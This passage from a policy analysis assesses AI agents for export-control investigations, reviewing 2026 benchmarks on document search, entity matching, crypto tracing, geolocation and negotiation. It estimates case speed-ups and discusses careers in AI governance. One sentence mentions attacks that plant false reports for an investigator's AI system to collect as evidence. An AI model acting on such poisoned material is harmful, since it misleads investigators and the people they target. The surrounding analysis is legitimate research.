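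Leaving something out of a report isn't always a mistake, so that score probably understates the agents' ability. But tracing a chip buyer requires depth most of all, because the real owner may be three companies up the ownership chain. Wikipedia is also easier to work with than a company register, and it doesn't cover new companies such as a four-month-old trading firm in Johor.

The New York Times has used an agent to search messier material, the roughly three million pages that the US Justice Department released on the financier Jeffrey Epstein (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026, *Epstein Files Engine*). When a reporter asks a question in plain English, the agent turns it into database queries, runs them on the files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines, and writes a report with citations. More than 100 journalists asked 4,500 questions in about four months. At least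 20 of the roughly 60 longer reports contributed to published stories.

Nguyen and colleagues say that the agent found leads in minutes that would otherwise have taken days, weeks or months, but they didn't time reporters working without it. The newspaper told its staff not to trust the agent's statistics and to check every finding against the original documents. Most leads failed that check.

A companion program flagged duplicate pages so that reporters could concentrate on new ones. It caught 86% of the duplicates, but only 28% of the roughly 630,000 pages it flagged were duplicates, so about 450,000 were flagged wrongly. The paper's sample query skips flagged pages. Some flagged pages differed from an earlier copy only in what officials had blacked out, and a reporter might find something new in those differences. An export investigator could lose evidence in the same way if two invoices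 were identical except for the recipient.

Lawyers have measured document review for much longer, because each side in a US lawsuit has to find and hand over relevant documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's trial on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. A generative AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, and 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant. An older machine-learning process found 64.4% of the relevant documents, and 39.2% of its selections were relevant.

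Most of that advantage came from how the firm set up the comparison. Junior lawyers filtered only the older system's selection, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the senior expert considered relevant. If the same lawyers had filtered both selections, the AI tool would have found 59.5% of the relevant documents and the older system 64%. Without the filter, the figures are 88% and 97%, though the older system reached 97% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman recommend methods they helped develop, but this correction doesn't depend on them.

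At these rates, the AI tool would pick out about 10,000 of the 45,000 documents, including about 2,900 of the 3,300 relevant ones. A prosecutor would have much less to read, but the roughly 400 relevant documents it missed could include the message that shows what a defendant knew, or one that helps the defence.

Human reviewers are a weak standard of comparison. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, two professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that either selected. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people with language models at choosing research papers for a review. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found between 82% and 83% of the eligible papers, and they kept similar shares of all the papers screened. Figalová and colleagues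 still advise against letting a model exclude papers unsupervised.

### Working out who is involved

Entity resolution has the strongest results. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested programs on 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. The rule-based program that analysts had been using scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 99.0%. A smaller model scored 98.2%, and an agency could run it on its own computers if its files were too sensitive to send to an AI company.

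These scores make every method look better than it is, because a third of the pairs are automatic matches and a program that called every pair a match would score 87%. The test is also weak evidence of how well the methods work on Chinese companies, because only 0.4% of the records have names in Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and the language models had the most trouble with names written in two different scripts. Smith and colleagues didn't test deliberate evasion.

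The closest published test to a whole investigation is *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers stolen cryptocurrency. It uses 24 real cases with 5.05 million transfer records. An agent starts with a few known transfers and has up to 50 rounds of queries to choose which accounts to follow. It then submits the transfers it classifies as part of the case.

On average, 80.8% of the transfers the agent submitted using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were correct, and it found 59.7% of those it should have found. In each of the three largest cases, however, it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped with most of the branches unexplored. In the BadgerDAO case, it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers but submitted only six transfers, of which one was correct.

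More rounds, or more agents working in parallel, might fix the failure in the large cases. Models are also getting better at keeping track of what they find. In the largest case, GPT-6 Astra submitted about half of the relevant transfers it had seen, while three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5% of theirs. But a public blockchain is unusually easy to investigate because it permanently records every transfer, whereas a dealer in Malaysia who sells a server for cash may leave no record for an agent to search.

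### Confirming the facts

Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the work of checking export documents. A program would compare the licence, invoice, air waybill, carrier's tracking data and warehouse log for a sample of chips, to find quantities or addresses that don't match. But they rate the effectiveness of these checks as low, because companies can forge papers and hide their owners. The comparison would not catch a careful forger who made all the records consistent.

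Photographs are harder to fake consistently, and agents have become good at recognising roughly where one was taken. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents turn, zoom and move through street-level images. On 42 rounds from the world championship of the game GeoGuessr, the best agent's average score was equivalent to a miss of about 207 km. The human figure was about 70 km, but it uses the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round, which sets a higher standard than either player's own average. The finalists had a map but only a minute per round, while the agents had no map and up to 40 steps.

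An investigator needs to identify the building, though, and precision on single photographs is still poor. *SpotAgent* (2026) placed 14% of the pictures in one standard test within a kilometre of their true location and 40% within 25 km. Street-level images of mainland China are scarce, so agents have little to compare a picture from Shenzhen with. The best agents in the test by Mao and colleagues also scored only 35% on tasks that required them to find, read or count nearby objects, which a remote inspector would need to do when walking a camera through a server room.

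Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found no shared benchmark for open-source investigation. Only one study had measured how often a complete system made things up, and it reported a rate of 4% under favourable conditions. Researchers had tested agents only in settings where nobody was trying to mislead the agents. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that analysts should remain responsible for verification, which is one of several understudied stages of the work.

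### Legal and diplomatic drafting

Tests of legal work now cover much more than multiple-choice questions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) includes litigation drafting, case-law research, and finding contradictions and ordering events in trial documents, all of which a prosecutor of chip-export cases needs to do. Lawyers don't yet agree on how to score such work, and the paper mainly compares grading by checklist with grading by preference. No public test appears to measure whether a judge would accept an AI agent's draft of a warrant application in an export case.

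Diplomacy has far fewer tests. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign-policy work. Seven of those used strategy games such as Diplomacy. Governments may have secret tests, but public ones are scarce because the best records of negotiations are confidential, nobody can observe what a different offer would have achieved, and officials disagree about what counts as success.

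Counting agreements isn't enough to judge how well an AI negotiates. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six invented countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. A program then carries out the deals, within limits such as how much each exporter can produce. A language model with ordinary prompting reached agreement 75% of the time, but its country's final economic score was only 57.1 out of 100. An agent that learned from the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. Similarly, an agreement with Singapore to share server records would be worth little if the records arrived a year late.

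### Why some tasks resist automation

Better models will raise many of these scores, but four other obstacles don't depend on model capability. Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others.

**The data cannot be obtained.** An agent can't search a record that nobody made or that its holder keeps private. New rules can change this quickly. The November 2026 licence requirement made the names of many buyers in Malaysia obtainable, and a power meter or a location check would create data that doesn't exist today. This obstacle is temporary wherever some authority can compel the holder to share the data or can install the sensor, but there is no current prospect of such an authority for a data centre in China.

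Smugglers can adapt to enforcement, and they can use the same models as investigators. A front company used to need someone to write its website, invoices and emails, but an AI agent can now produce them cheaply. If a screen catches 90% of front companies and a smuggler sets up 20, two will get through on average. The smuggler could find out which ones by first ordering ordinary computers through all 20 and seeing which companies attract questions. Palmieri and colleagues also describe attacks on investigators' tools, such as planting false reports that an AI system will later collect as evidence.

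This contest will last as long as the trade is profitable, but governments can choose which checks to rely on. Checks based on physical limits, or on the movement of servers and money, should hold up better than checks on text. A language model can write a convincing invoice, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light or make a dummy server run a calculation, and smugglers still have to move real servers and receive real money.

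**The law requires a responsible person.** The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) gives examples. The EU's AI Act will require that a designated person can question and override high-risk systems. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the competence and authority to overrule the machine. In an American chip case, an agent swears to the facts in a warrant application and a jury decides guilt.

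Legislators could relax some of these requirements, though they are very unlikely to give up the jury. More likely, the requirements will stay but people will do less of the work. An official who had to approve 200 machine-written licence decisions in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers become less able to catch errors as AI takes over more of the thinking, because they lose first-hand command of the work. An agency could measure this by slipping files with known mistakes in among the ones an official reviews and counting how many the official catches.

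**The outcome depends on another party's consent.** An agent can draft a data-sharing agreement, translate it and predict objections, but it can't consent on Singapore's behalf. A treaty could replace hundreds of requests with one standing permission, and Nvidia can make location checks a condition of doing business with it. Both would reduce how often BIS has to ask, but the other party must still agree at the start and can later withdraw. This is therefore probably the most lasting of the four obstacles.

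### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a case takes 100 hours of staff time, 60 of them on data work. If agents make the data work ten times faster, it takes 6 hours and the whole case takes 46, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the data work took no time, the other 40 hours would remain, so the case could be at most 2.5 times faster.

In general, if data work takes a share d of the time and becomes s times faster, then

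overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − d) + d/s).

The 60% is an assumption, and the answer changes a lot with it.

| Share of time spent on data work | Data work ten times faster | Data work instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |

So even if analysts became 5 to 10 times as productive, as CSIS predicted, whole cases would speed up by much less. Checking the agents' work also takes time. If it added 10 hours to the case above, the total would be 56 hours and the speed-up only 1.8 times.

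This calculation leaves out the time agents can save on legal work. If 25 of the remaining 40 hours go on drafting and reading, and agents make those tasks five times faster, the case takes 6 + 5 + 15 = 26 hours, which is 3.8 times faster than before. The last 15 hours are for interviews, hearings and talks with other governments.

Faster screening also changes which cases an agency opens. An office with 2,000 hours for first looks can examine 100 leads at 20 hours each, or 1,000 at two hours each. If its lawyers can finish only 20 cases a year, faster screening won't raise that number, but it lets the office pick the strongest 20 from 1,000 leads instead of 100. The formula doesn't count this improvement in case quality. The improvement depends on ranking the leads well, since BIS already has more leads than it can follow up.

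Staff hours also differ from calendar time, as the seventeen-month delay over Megaspeed showed.

### Two views on choosing work in AI governance

People who want to work on AI governance disagree about what this means for their careers. One view is that AI will soon do technical governance tasks, as well as other technical research. David Demitri Africa, who writes about hiring for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as intended), expects AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in that field within 6 to 12 months, and advises against hiring people mainly for such work. Building a customs classifier to a known design and converting a chip count into FLOP are similarly well-specified tasks. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that AI could also help speed up risk evaluation, coordination and governance mechanisms.

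The other view is that human work will remain the limiting factor because it provides access, judgment and negotiation. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects AI to surpass people on questions of fact but thinks people should keep making the judgments where values conflict. One such judgment is whether to delay a lawful hospital's servers to catch one more smuggler. The European Commission summarised a discussion of policy work in which participants concluded that AI can search for evidence quickly, but that people have to build trust and negotiate.

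The part of this second view that relies on people being better at persuasion may not last, because a stronger model could overtake them. The Commission's summary mentions a bird-identification task on which people scored 81%, AI 73% and the two together 90%. Schneier points out that people and computers together were once strongest at chess too, but the best computer now wins alone. The argument from authority is stronger, because a Singaporean minister needs to know who will answer for a promise, even if a machine worded it well.

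The evidence on matching records and reviewing documents supports the first view for anyone whose main skill is processing data to someone else's specification. Governments will probably take longer than Africa's timetable, because their data is held in old systems and restricted by law. That delay creates work for people who can obtain the data, understand export law and direct AI agents. Knowing Mandarin or Malay would also help with interviews and with catching the name-matching errors that models still make.

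Even when skills are scarce, there may be few jobs that need them. A government needs only a few people to negotiate with Singapore, and it usually picks those with years of experience. Many investigators gained that experience by doing the searches that AI agents are now taking over. Agencies that automate this junior work will need another way to train people. For example, recruits could work through closed cases without AI, then compare their findings with what the investigators established.
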